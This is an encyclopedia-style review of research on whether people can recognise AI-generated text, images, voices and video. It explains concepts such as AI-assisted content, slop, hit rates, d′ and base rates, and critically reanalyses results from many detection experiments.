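# Public Ability to Recognise AI-Generated Websites and Content, and Ways to Improve It

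## What counts as AI-generated content, and how is the ability to spot it measured?

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that an artificial intelligence (AI) model produces with little human input beyond a typed instruction, called a prompt. It spread quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that by August 2026 about 24% of the web pages open to automated crawlers contained text that a model had written or edited. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people without special training can tell AI-generated content from human work. Others have tested whether people do better with training, habits of checking sources, labels, or detectors (programs that estimate from the content itself whether a model produced it).

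The origin of a piece of content (who or what made it) is different from its quality (whether it is accurate and useful), though people often confuse the two in everyday conversation. For example, a page about tides may be right or wrong whether a chatbot or a person wrote it.

### From human-made to AI-generated

AI-assisted content falls between content that a person made alone and content that a model made from a prompt. A person drafts or directs it, and a model then edits, polishes or extends it. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the model to change text the user had supplied. This suggests that editing is a common use of these tools, though it doesn't show how much published text is AI-assisted.

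If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, every word has one author, so a yes-or-no question about origin can still work. But if the person asks the model to paraphrase their paragraph, it may replace every word while keeping the person's ideas and their order. Thai and colleagues argue that no word or sentence in such a text has a single author, so "did AI write this?" has no correct answer. They instead measure how much the model changed by comparing the text before and after editing with a similarity measure. Identical versions score zero, and heavier rewriting scores higher. Asking a model to "Fix any mistakes" produces a low score, while "Make it more descriptive" produces a much higher one even though the content stays close to the original. Three people with long exposure to AI writing compared edited versions of 100 texts, and their choices agreed reasonably well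 with the measure, at about 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The amount of editing depends on both how much of a text was changed and how heavily. *MixDetect* (2026) multiplies these two values, so very different edits can get the same score. In a hypothetical example, lightly editing half of a text (0.5 × 0.2) and completely rewriting a tenth of it (0.1 × 1.0) would both score 0.1.

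Classifying text that mixes human and AI writing as simply one or the other causes practical problems. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) ask whether human writing minimally polished by AI should count as AI-generated, and found that the twelve detectors they tested frequently flagged it as such. Edited text also has a different style from fully generated text, not just a milder version of the same one. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares 45,000 human-written and AI-generated texts with 273,420 AI-edited ones on 14 features of style. In fully generated text, variety of vocabulary and entropy, a measure of unpredictability, rose together, while in edited text variety rose slightly and entropy fell. Knowing what chatbot prose looks like may therefore be of little help in recognising human prose polished by AI.

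Readers seem to see content made by a person and AI together as closer to human work than to AI work, at least when the label names the human first. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants who saw comments labelled "human with AI assistance" frequently described them as a person's work that a tool had tidied up, and often thought the person was still accountable for them.

Institutions define AI-generated content differently. Under Amazon's *Content Guidelines* for self-published books, text created by an AI tool is AI-generated even if the author edits it heavily afterwards, and the author must tell Amazon. If the author wrote the text and used AI only to brainstorm or refine it, it is AI-assisted and the author need not disclose this. The first draft of the European Union's voluntary code on labelling drew a different distinction. According to the law firm Ashurst's *Transparency of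 AI-generated content*, the draft defined "fully AI-generated" content as having no authentic human-authored input, while "AI-assisted" content included photographs with objects removed, replaced faces and voices, and AI text in the style of a particular person. A book that a chatbot drafted and a novelist rewrote is AI-generated under Amazon's rules, but would probably have been AI-assisted under the EU draft. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the next version removed the distinction completely.

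Ordinary users may not accept such categories. One participant in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) regarded AI object removal as routine editing because anyone could do the same by hand in Photoshop. The paper also cites a finding that only 9 of 40 platforms explicitly defined AI-generated content or a related concept.

Researchers also have to decide how much AI involvement makes a page count as AI-generated, and their choice affects the share they report. Visokay and colleagues count a page if a model generated or revised its text. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* uses a detector that scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counts every page that scores 0.2 or above. Pew reasonably chose that threshold to bring its results into line with those of a commercial detector, but a threshold of 0.5 would give a smaller share of the same pages.

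### Slop

AI slop is low-quality AI-generated content made cheaply and in bulk. Calling content slop is a judgement about its quality as well as its origin, and people disagree about how much each should count. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, quote the Cambridge Dictionary's definition of slop as online content "of very low quality, especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". The word "especially" means that slop can include human-made content. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) also allow for this in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, where they point out that readers can take human writing for slop and that some AI text does not read as slop.

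Shaib and colleagues looked for slop in the text itself. They asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology and philosophy to define it, and sorted the answers into three themes. Information utility covers relevance and density (substance relative to length). Information quality covers factual accuracy and bias. Style covers coherence, tone and structure, which includes repetition and formulaic patterns. Professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, decided whether each was slop, and highlighted the faulty passages.

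The three copy-editors largely agreed on which passages to highlight but not on which documents were slop, which is a problem for anyone who wants a test for slop. Between 64% and 80% of highlights matched, depending on the pair of editors. Agreement on whether a document was slop was hardly better than chance, with scores of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance. Correcting for how seldom the editors used the label raised the scores only to between 0.07 and 0.21. Documents with more highlights were labelled slop more often, and all seven faults made the label more likely, but the editors had no common standard for how many bad passages made a bad article. The faults that mattered also depended on the kind of text. Factual and structural faults counted most in the short answers, while tone, coherence, relevance and density were among those that counted in news.

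Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that any sharp boundary exists. They describe slop as a family resemblance, a category whose members share overlapping features with no single test for membership, and propose three typical properties:

- Superficial competence: the item has a finish that would once have taken skill, with little substance or intent beneath it, like a grammatical office memo that communicates nothing.
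- Asymmetric effort: it took far less work than the same thing would take without AI.
- Mass producibility: it belongs to a system that can turn out and distribute such items in bulk.

The second and third properties describe how an item was made, which a reader cannot observe from a single page. Kommers and colleagues also object to treating slop as mere pollution. They argue that people want more niche content than humans can supply at a reasonable cost, and that critics have been wrong about "low" culture before, as when Clement Greenberg in 1939 dismissed as kitsch the popular songs that Americans now honour as the Great American Songbook. Li and Banks note the objection that this argument leaves out hidden social harms, privacy and the erosion of creative communities.

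Li and Banks analysed 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, dating from January 2023 to October 2025. Users complained most often about defects in the content, such as distorted bodies, cruelty, broken plots and false facts. They also blamed platforms for pushing the material at them, described ways of resisting it, and sometimes admitted to enjoying it. From these comments, Li and Banks define visual slop as AI-generated content that has built-in flaws ("constitutional defects"), whose worth audiences dispute, and that platform mechanisms, such as payment for views, help to produce and spread. Their sample probably overstates how hostile the wider public is, because they searched for a derogatory term, partly in forums devoted to slop.

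In 35 posts or comments in that sample, users rejected content because a machine had made it, whatever it looked like. Some users liked an image with a message of acceptance but asked for a human artist to redraw it. Judging content by its origin is coherent for art, where the maker's effort may be part of the value, but much less convincing for a page of tax advice, which is right or wrong whoever wrote it.

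### How the experiments work

Experiments on recognition nearly always test whether people can identify an item's origin. In the simplest design, participants see one item at a time and say whether AI or a human made it. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), for example, each person saw ten real portraits and ten AI-generated ones. In the paired design, participants see two items and pick the one that a human (or an AI model) made.

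Guessing gives 50% accuracy in a paired test, and also in a single-item test if half the items are AI-generated. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 studies, therefore compares results with 50%. That baseline is misleading when the mix is uneven. For example, one set of chats in *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests AI models as judges, contains 239 AI texts and 61 human ones. A judge who answered "AI" every time would be right 80% of the time without being able to tell the two apart.

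Showing items in pairs reduces the effect of general suspicion, because a participant who suspects everything still has to choose one item. Participants may still favour a position, and *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) treats bias in its two-interval Turing test as a tendency to favour one interval over the other. A paired test also measures detection only if one item in each pair is known to be the correct answer. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot, after warning half of them that a detector would scan their work. Then 251 judges went through 1,999 pairs, choosing the piece "written by a human", and picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. Both writers had access to the chatbot, so neither choice was correct, and the figure measures what people take for human writing rather than their ability to detect AI.

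Results also depend on whether participants know that AI may be involved. Ramos includes a study of conversations in which people who had been told that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, against 52% for people who had not. The study had only 21 participants, all women, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 786 people worked together by text chat with undisclosed AI agents among their teammates. Participants were asked only afterwards whether each teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as a third option. This is closer to ordinary life online, where people are not told that they are being tested. Scores from participants who know they are looking for AI probably overstate the public's ability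 to recognise it.

The studies in Ramos's review differ so much in design that he did not average their results. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%, but neither extreme is very informative. The 100% comes from two expert poets. The 28% is how often 20 language instructors correctly identified machine translations. Judging their ability also requires knowing how often they mistook human translations for machine ones, because instructors who rarely answered "machine" about any text would also get a low figure.

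### Hit rate, false alarm rate and d′

Measuring how well people spot AI-generated content requires testing them on human-made items too. The hit rate is the share of AI-generated items that a judge correctly calls AI-generated. The false alarm rate is the share of human-made items that the judge wrongly calls AI-generated. A judge with an 80% hit rate and an 80% false alarm rate shows no ability to tell the two kinds of item apart.

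Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements of this kind, turns the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The formula assumes that every item leaves the judge with some impression of how AI-like it is. These impressions form one bell curve for human items and another for AI items, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the curves coincide and the judge is guessing. A negative value means AI items seem more human to the judge than the human items do.

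The judge answers "AI" whenever the impression passes some cut-off. A suspicious person sets it low and gets more hits and more false alarms together; a trusting person sets it high and gets fewer of both. This leaning is response bias. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) gives the usual formula:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A negative c means a person leans towards answering "AI", and a positive c means they lean towards "human" or "real". Suppose one person has 60% hits and 50% false alarms, and another has 30% hits and 22% false alarms. The first catches twice as much AI content, but both have a d′ of about 0.25, so they differ only in how readily they say "AI".

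In the teammates experiment, participants labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones as AI. That gives a d′ of 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257, so participants may have been guessing. Yan and colleagues call the bias towards answering "human" slight because a different bias measure, β, was 1.065, where 1 is neutral. But β stays near 1 whenever d′ is near zero, however strong the bias. The same two rates give a c of about 0.54, which indicates a more than slight bias. Part of that comes from counting "not sure" as a failure to say "AI". Excluding those answers raises the hit rate to about 38% and lowers c to about 0.37, while d′ barely changes.

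Two technicalities affect comparisons between studies. First, z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so researchers adjust perfect scores. The portrait study adds half an item to each count, which lowers the d′ of one AI model, Claude Fable 5, from 5.50 to 3.41. With this adjustment and ten items of each kind, the highest possible d′ is about 3.4, for a person who gets all twenty right. Second, comparing two items is easier than judging one. A person with a d′ of 1 and no bias towards either answer would be right about 69% of the time on single items and about 76% on pairs, so raw percentages from the two designs are not directly comparable.

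### What a judgement is worth

When a page looks AI-generated to a reader, the chance that it is AI-generated depends on the base rate, which is the share of AI-generated items among everything the reader encounters.

Two hypothetical judges each look at the same 400 pages, a quarter of which are AI-generated. That is roughly the share Visokay and colleagues estimate, including edited text. The first judge has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 50%. The second has a hit rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of 4%, a level that only a few practised readers approach.

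The first judge flags 60 of the 100 AI pages and 150 of the 300 human ones, so 29% of the flagged pages are AI-generated. AI pages make up 25% of all 400 pages, so a flag from this judge is very weak evidence that a page is AI-generated. The second judge flags 93 AI pages and 12 human ones, so 89% of the flagged pages are AI-generated.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 93% |
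| False alarm rate | 50% | 4% |
| d′ | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| Accuracy when half the items are AI | 55% | 94.5% |
| Chance that a flagged page is AI, base rate 25% | 29% | 89% |
| Chance that a flagged page is AI, base rate 5% | 6% | 55% |

In the bottom row, where only one page in twenty is AI-generated, nearly half of the pages the second judge labels as AI were written by humans. The judge is as skilled as before, but human pages are so numerous that mislabelling even 4% of them produces many errors.

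A sensible judge would account for the base rate by requiring stronger evidence where AI content is rare. *Represented but misread* tests whether AI judges do this by adding a sentence to the prompt that gives the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%. Going from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds that a given text is AI-generated by 16, making the judge much more willing to answer "AI" without changing its sensitivity (d′). Likewise, people in an experiment where half the items are fake have reason to be more suspicious than people reading the news, so hit rates and false alarm rates from the laboratory will not carry over unchanged to everyday life. d′ should carry over better, provided the items in the experiment resemble what people encounter.

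## Can ordinary readers tell AI-written text from human writing?

When asked whether a person or an AI model wrote a text, most people do slightly better than guessing, and in some experiments they do no better at all. The broadest review of the evidence, by Ramos, covers 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on images and voices as well as text. In 17 of the studies (2,285 participants), the researchers were not confident that people could beat chance. In six others (916 participants) they were, and the remaining seven were inconclusive. People did worst on text. Only two of the 24 text results were clearly above 50%: Hungarian readers judged 66% of narrative texts correctly, and people who knew that their chat partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time.

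The count of 17 against six probably understates what readers can do, because it tallies researchers' conclusions rather than participants' scores. In one of the 17 studies, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. Their hit rate of 57% and false alarm rate of 36% give a d′ of about 0.5, which is poor but better than guessing.

Seven of the 30 studies also had fewer than ten judges. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of judges, not the number of judgements. This is defensible, since one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, but it means that a very small study can hardly ever show that people beat chance. Two people who rated personal statements for a physical therapy course were 97% and 99% accurate, yet their result doesn't count as clearly above 50%, because with two judges even a perfect score would have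 a lower limit of about 34%. A result that is "not clearly above chance" therefore sometimes means only that the study had too few judges to tell.

Ramos searched only Scopus, for papers in English. The search returned 22,541 records sorted by relevance, and he stopped after screening 1,200 because the last 100 contained nothing eligible. He may have missed relevant studies further down the list or outside Scopus. The tasks in the studies he found range from restaurant reviews to spinal radiology reports, and many of the judges were surgeons, clinicians or lecturers rather than ordinary readers. The review is good evidence that reliable recognition is rare, but it can't show how far a typical reader's accuracy is from chance. Larger experiments on everyday text are more useful for that.

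### News and short stories

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 people through the website JudgeGPT. Participants used separate sliders to rate whether a machine or a human wrote each fragment and whether it was fake or legitimate. Six models wrote the machine texts, from OpenAI's GPT-4o down to small models that anyone can download. Human and machine texts got almost the same average score for source, only 0.04 standard deviations apart. No model was easier to spot than the others.

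This evidence is weaker than it looks, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If participants saw them in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgements were of human texts, so the margin of error on the gap is roughly 0.3 standard deviations either way. The experiment makes it unlikely that readers are good at telling the two apart, but they could still be slightly better than guessing. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Loth and colleagues state that each participant judged at least five fragments and typically 12, but 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people is only about two each.

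Participants who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. Loth and colleagues take this as a sign that people can learn to analyse texts better. But nearly every text was machine-written, so these participants may have scored well just by being more suspicious.

Accuracy also rose during the first 15 to 20 fragments of a session and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". Loth and colleagues attribute the fall to fatigue. That is plausible, though fewer than a quarter of participants got that far, and those who did may not be typical.

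Readers sometimes do worse than chance at telling AI-written fiction from human fiction. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran three experiments for *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). In two of them, a total of 905 people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story and tried to say which was which. Both stories had the same theme, and readers picked the human author about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Some news reports, such as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), gave only the lower figure.

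The paper's abstract accurately describes both results as "no better than chance", but guessing would almost never produce a figure as low as 40% if the 905 readers were split roughly evenly between the two experiments. Readers in the experiment with the 40% result must have noticed some difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, a study with pairs of Czech texts, suggests how this can happen. Participants tended to assume that the text that was easier to read was the human one, but they found the human text easier in only about 30% of pairs, so relying on that assumption would usually lead to the wrong answer.

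Sears and Weisberg's other experiment fits this explanation. They gave 1,682 adults one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and told each reader, sometimes falsely, that a human or an AI had written it. Readers rated the AI-generated stories higher for quality and found them more absorbing. But they also rated a story higher if they believed a human had written it, and the highest ratings went to AI-generated stories that readers thought a human had written. An earlier version of the paper reports the same pattern with 1,498 readers. If people expect human fiction to be better but prefer the AI fiction, they will tend to credit the AI story to the human.

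Six stories are too few to show that readers prefer AI fiction in general, since three other human authors might have done better. The evidence for the label's effect is stronger. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which readers consistently gave poems and stories lower ratings when they believed AI had written them.

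### Edited posts and group chats

A lot of online text is AI-assisted rather than AI-generated, which may make it harder for readers to recognise. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) took six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's much smaller Gemma 3 4B, rewrite each one with four prompts. Each of the 214 participants read one original post and three rewritten versions of other posts. They rated the posts for trustworthiness and transparency before anyone mentioned AI, and afterwards judged whether a human had written each post without AI.

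Participants were right about 67.3% of the human posts and 43.0% of the rewritten ones, or 49.1% of all posts. These results show that readers could detect the rewriting to some extent, although Joos and colleagues describe the overall accuracy as near chance and conclude that readers can't detect it.

The 49.1% is low for two reasons that have little to do with ability. Participants answered "don't know" in 13.2% of cases, which count as not correct. Three-quarters of the posts were also rewritten, so people who tended to answer "human" scored lower than they would have with an even mix. Excluding the "don't know" answers, participants called rewritten posts AI in 276 of 551 answers (50%), and human posts AI in 48 of 192 (25%). These rates give a d′ of about 0.7, and with an even mix of posts, accuracy would have been about 63%. However, there were only six original posts, so one or two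 unusual ones could have affected the result.

Recognition varied somewhat with the prompt. Readers recognised 38.7% of the posts that a model had rewritten after the instruction "Refine this post", and 48.6% of those where it had also added a new idea. Telling the model not to sound like AI didn't help hide its involvement, as readers recognised 44.6% of those posts. On average, readers found the rewritten posts about as trustworthy as the originals, with a difference of 0.016 on a five-point scale.

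Live conversation did not make AI easier to recognise in the teammates experiment by Yan and colleagues, even though people could ask questions and see how their partners reacted. Participants worked in groups of three on one of three tasks. The d′ was 0.22 for creative writing, 0.15 for ranking items by their survival value and −0.02 for an ethical dilemma, and none of these was clearly different from zero. However, when participants rated how human each teammate seemed, they gave AI teammates an average of 5.10 out of 7 and humans 5.40, a small but statistically significant difference. People seem to have faintly sensed a difference, but not strongly enough to change many of their answers.

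Yan and colleagues also calculated a sensitivity score (d′) for each participant, found that the scores clustered around zero, and concluded that nobody was very good at the task. Their data can't support this conclusion, because each participant judged only two teammates, and in some groups both were AI or both were human. Even a very skilled judge could not have stood out. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that skilled judges of written text do exist.

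### Why some texts are easier than others

Genre probably has a large effect on accuracy. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers recognised 154 of 160 answers by specialists and 112 of 160 by chatbots, or 83% overall. People did far worse with the short stories, LinkedIn posts and group chats. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists read the published abstracts of 15 studies in their own field, along with three AI versions of each. They recognised 62.4% of the human abstracts and 49.3% of the AI ones.

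Both tests used specialised medical text, but abstracts follow a strict format, and all four versions described the same study. A specialist answering a question can be brief, informal or opinionated, while a chatbot will probably answer in its usual style. Readers can only recognise AI text when it differs from what a person would have written, and some genres leave little room for difference. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people judged whether short justifications of moral and non-moral choices were written by a human or an AI. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%, which falls between the results of the two medical tests.

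The table compares five of these results. Undecided answers count here as not saying "AI", so the d′ for the LinkedIn posts is slightly lower than the one above.

| Text | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in a group chat | 31.7% | 27.6% | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Urology abstracts | 49.3% | 37.6% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Academic texts (63 lecturers) | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
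| AI-altered LinkedIn posts | 43.0% | 22.4% | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Answers to retina questions | 70.0% | 3.8% | 2.30 | 0.63 |

The bias is positive in every row, meaning readers leaned towards answering "human" even though the researchers had asked them about AI. This is why they often scored better on human texts than on AI texts.

It is less clear whether language matters. Models learn from much more English than Hungarian or Japanese, so their mistakes might be easier to notice in those languages. The Hungarian result in Ramos's review is consistent with that, but a Japanese one is not. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 public comments by people with 350 by seven AI models. Software could generally separate them by phrase patterns, sequences of parts of speech and the use of common function words,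 but human readers struggled to tell them apart.

The studies don't show that longer texts are easier to identify, even though they contain more evidence. In Ramos's review, 20 experienced surgeons who read full manuscripts of about 2,500 words identified the author correctly only 54% of the time. German readers did much better with chat messages cut to 25 words. *Represented but misread* mentions an experiment, not yet published, in which people's judgements of these messages reached an AUC of 0.82. This means that a randomly chosen AI message had an 82% chance of being rated more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one. If the figure comes from averaging several readers' ratings, a single reader would do worse. The surgeons and the German readers differed in too many ways for this to be a test of length. A proper test would cut the same texts to different lengths.

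People who read Sears and Weisberg's stories in pairs were right only 40% and 52% of the time, although pairs should make the task easier by giving readers something to compare. The comparison helps only if readers know what to look for. If they believe that the smoother text is the human one, seeing both texts makes it easier to apply the wrong rule.

The choice of answers also affects the scores. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* tested human writing, AI writing and texts in between, and let raters answer "mixture". Raters were right about only 19% of the texts, but this figure can't be compared with the others because guessing would not give 50% on this test. Their "human" and "AI" answers are more informative. They gave one of these two answers for 18 of the 30 purely human texts, and were wrong about 13 of those 18. They did the same for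 13 of the 30 purely AI texts, and were wrong about ten. As with the short stories, this looks more like a mistaken belief about AI writing than like guessing.

Newer models are not always harder to recognise. People recognised the German chat messages fairly well, although they came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in 2026. The old and small models in the JudgeGPT experiment seemed no easier to spot than GPT-4o. The same model's writing can also be hard to recognise in one genre and easier in another. Urologists recognised only 40.0% of the abstracts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lower share than for the other two models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On LinkedIn, readers recognised 48.9% of the posts rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 37.2% of those rewritten by the much weaker Gemma. Joos and colleagues suggest that Claude's writing is more polished but also sounds more like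 AI. These results may not hold for the stronger models released since.

### When nobody warns the reader

Nearly all these participants knew, at least by the time they answered, that some of the texts might come from AI. People reading a website usually have no such warning. Only one study in Ramos's review directly compares accuracy with and without a warning. In that study, the small one already mentioned, accuracy was 85% with a warning and 52% without. If all 21 participants are counted in both conditions, the 95% intervals are about 65% to 95% with a warning and 32% to 71% without. These intervals overlap, so the true effect could be much smaller than 33 points.

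Still, a warning probably has some effect, because people normally assume that they are talking to another person and don't look for evidence against it. Someone who knows that their partner may be a chatbot can watch for odd replies and ask test questions, while someone told only afterwards has to rely on memory. But a warning is not enough by itself. The people who read the short stories knew what they were looking for and still failed, and Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, found that people often rely on the wrong signs.

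Without a warning, people rarely suspect that a text was written by AI. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, participants read a message about a policy and chose its most likely author from seven options, including an expert, a group of people, a teenager and an AI program. AI was chosen by 5.6% of those who read an AI-generated message (the hit rate) and 5.3% of those who read a human message (the false alarm rate), which gives a d′ of about 0.03. The list probably lowered both rates, because only one of the options was AI.

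Yan and colleagues didn't warn their participants either, but they asked directly whether each teammate was human or AI, and participants answered "AI" about 29% of the time. A question's wording can apparently make people several times more likely to say "AI" without making them noticeably better at telling AI teammates from human ones. A general warning about AI content could have the same effect.

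In the earlier example of 400 pages, 100 of which are AI-generated, readers who suspected pages at the same rates as those in the policy experiment would suspect about 6 of the AI pages and 16 of the 300 human ones. About a quarter of the pages they suspected would be AI-generated, the same share as among all the pages, so they would do about as well by picking pages at random. Readers who did as well as those in the LinkedIn study would suspect 43 AI pages and 67 human ones. They would do a little better than random picking, but they would still be wrong about 61% of the pages they suspected and would miss more than half of the AI pages. They would also have to consider who wrote every page, as the participants did, which few people do when they read.

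## Can people tell AI-generated images, voices and video from real ones?

People do slightly better than guessing at telling most AI-generated images, voices and video from real ones, but their accuracy varies widely between generators. In one 2026 experiment, viewers recognised about three-quarters of the clips from some video generators but only a quarter of those from another.

### Results up to 2024

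Deepfakes are AI-generated media that look or sound real, often made to deceive. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%). Because the interval includes 50%, Diel and colleagues concluded that detection was not significantly above chance, though a true average of 60% would fit the data at least as well as 50%.

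A later meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion from almost the same average. It covered only still pictures of faces, in 36 studies with 13,197 participants. It found that average accuracy was 56.1%, which was above chance. Results varied greatly between studies, so the average is a poor guide to how well people will do on any particular set of pictures.

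Two large surveys compared several media. For *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), Frank, Herbert and colleagues recruited 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in the summer of 2022 and analysed the answers of 2,609. Each person rated images, voices or news texts, half of them AI-generated. For *As Good as a Coin Toss* (2024), Cooke, Edwards and colleagues tested 1,276 North Americans on images, voices and video, and asked them to go through the items as quickly as they would browse a social media feed. Overall accuracy was 51.2%.

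| Accuracy | Images | Voices | Video | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diel and colleagues | 53.2% | 62.1% | 57.3% | 52.0% |
| Frank and colleagues, United States | 48.6% | 50.6% | – | 51.5% |
| Frank and colleagues, Germany | 45.9% | 59.2% | – | 54.5% |
| Frank and colleagues, China | 49.9% | 51.7% | – | 52.5% |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49.4% | 53.7% | 50.7% silent, 54.5% with sound | – |

In both surveys people mostly answered "real". Cooke's participants correctly identified 64.6% of the real items but only 38.8% of those with AI-generated content, which gives a d′ of about 0.09. The German participants in Frank's survey rated 79% of the AI-generated faces as human but only 71% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.25. Their set was difficult because the researchers who first assembled the pictures had removed faces with obvious faults.

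The 54.5% accuracy for video with sound may understate how well people could tell real clips from fake ones. Cooke's participants chose from four options for each of these clips: all real, only the picture fake, only the sound fake, or both fake. If only the exact option counted as correct, guessing would have given 25%.

### Photographs and portraits

The largest set of judgements comes from an online quiz by Microsoft. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from 12,500 players during one week of August 2024. Players were right 62% of the time, and about two-thirds of the pictures were AI-generated. They recognised 63% of the AI-generated pictures but mistook about 40% of the real ones for AI, so they would have scored about 61% on an even mix.

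*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports a lower score of 54% from 165 people who judged portraits. Pavão made the AI portraits with version 7 of the image generator Midjourney, using descriptions of real photographs as prompts, and kept only the most realistic results. The title overstates the finding, because 54% over 233 sessions of 20 pictures is a small but fairly clear improvement on guessing. The participants came mainly through personal and professional networks and probably knew more about AI than most people.

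Much of the gap between 62% and 54% could come from how the researchers chose their pictures. Roca and colleagues deliberately mixed easy and difficult images, while Pavão wanted the hardest cases. Another team selected the 450 most photorealistic-looking images from 3,000 AI-generated ones, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*. Selecting the most convincing images makes sense for studying deception, since deceivers also discard their failures, but it gives a lower score than people would get on the AI pictures they ordinarily see.

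It isn't clear whether faces are easier to judge than other subjects. Microsoft's players did best on people and worst on landscapes, whereas Cooke's participants did worst on faces (46.6%) and best on landscapes (54.7%). Both teams explain their result by the special way humans perceive faces. Roca and colleagues suggest that this skill makes abnormalities easier to notice, while Cooke and colleagues suggest that people take in a face as a whole and so overlook faulty details. Because face perception can be used to explain either result, it isn't much help in predicting whether people will do better or worse on faces in another study.

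The choice of generator may matter more. Microsoft's players recognised fewer than half of the faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, even though they did well on images of people overall. Frank's participants, who did worse than chance on faces, also saw GAN images. But the generator can't fully explain the difficulty, because Cooke and colleagues found that faces were still harder to judge after allowing for the model that made each image.

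### Video from recent generators

Several controlled experiments have tested people on video from generators released in 2025 and 2026, though most used silent clips lasting a few seconds. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the general public. In November 2025, 973 American adults watched clips of everyday scenes, such as people cooking or glaciers melting. The AI-generated clips came from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. Each participant judged 18 clips, half of them real, and average accuracy was 62.5%. Unlike most groups in these studies, the participants showed no bias towards answering "real".

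Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, got a similar overall result of 60% from 87 people, with large differences between techniques. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those made from a text prompt alone. The prompt-only clips came from Veo 3 and the animated stills from Lightricks' LTX Video, so the difference may be due to the models rather than the techniques. Viewers answered "AI" only about 47% of the time when half the clips were AI-generated, which doesn't support the paper's claim that they were biased towards assuming clips were AI-generated. They did distrust nature scenes, however, and were right about only 48% of the real ones.

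In *DF26: We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed students five-second silent clips of one person speaking. The students recognised 52.6% of the clips from seven recent generators as fake, which Shykula and colleagues call near chance. But they called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they could tell the two apart better than the subtitle suggests. Their d′ was about 0.77, higher than in most of the other experiments.

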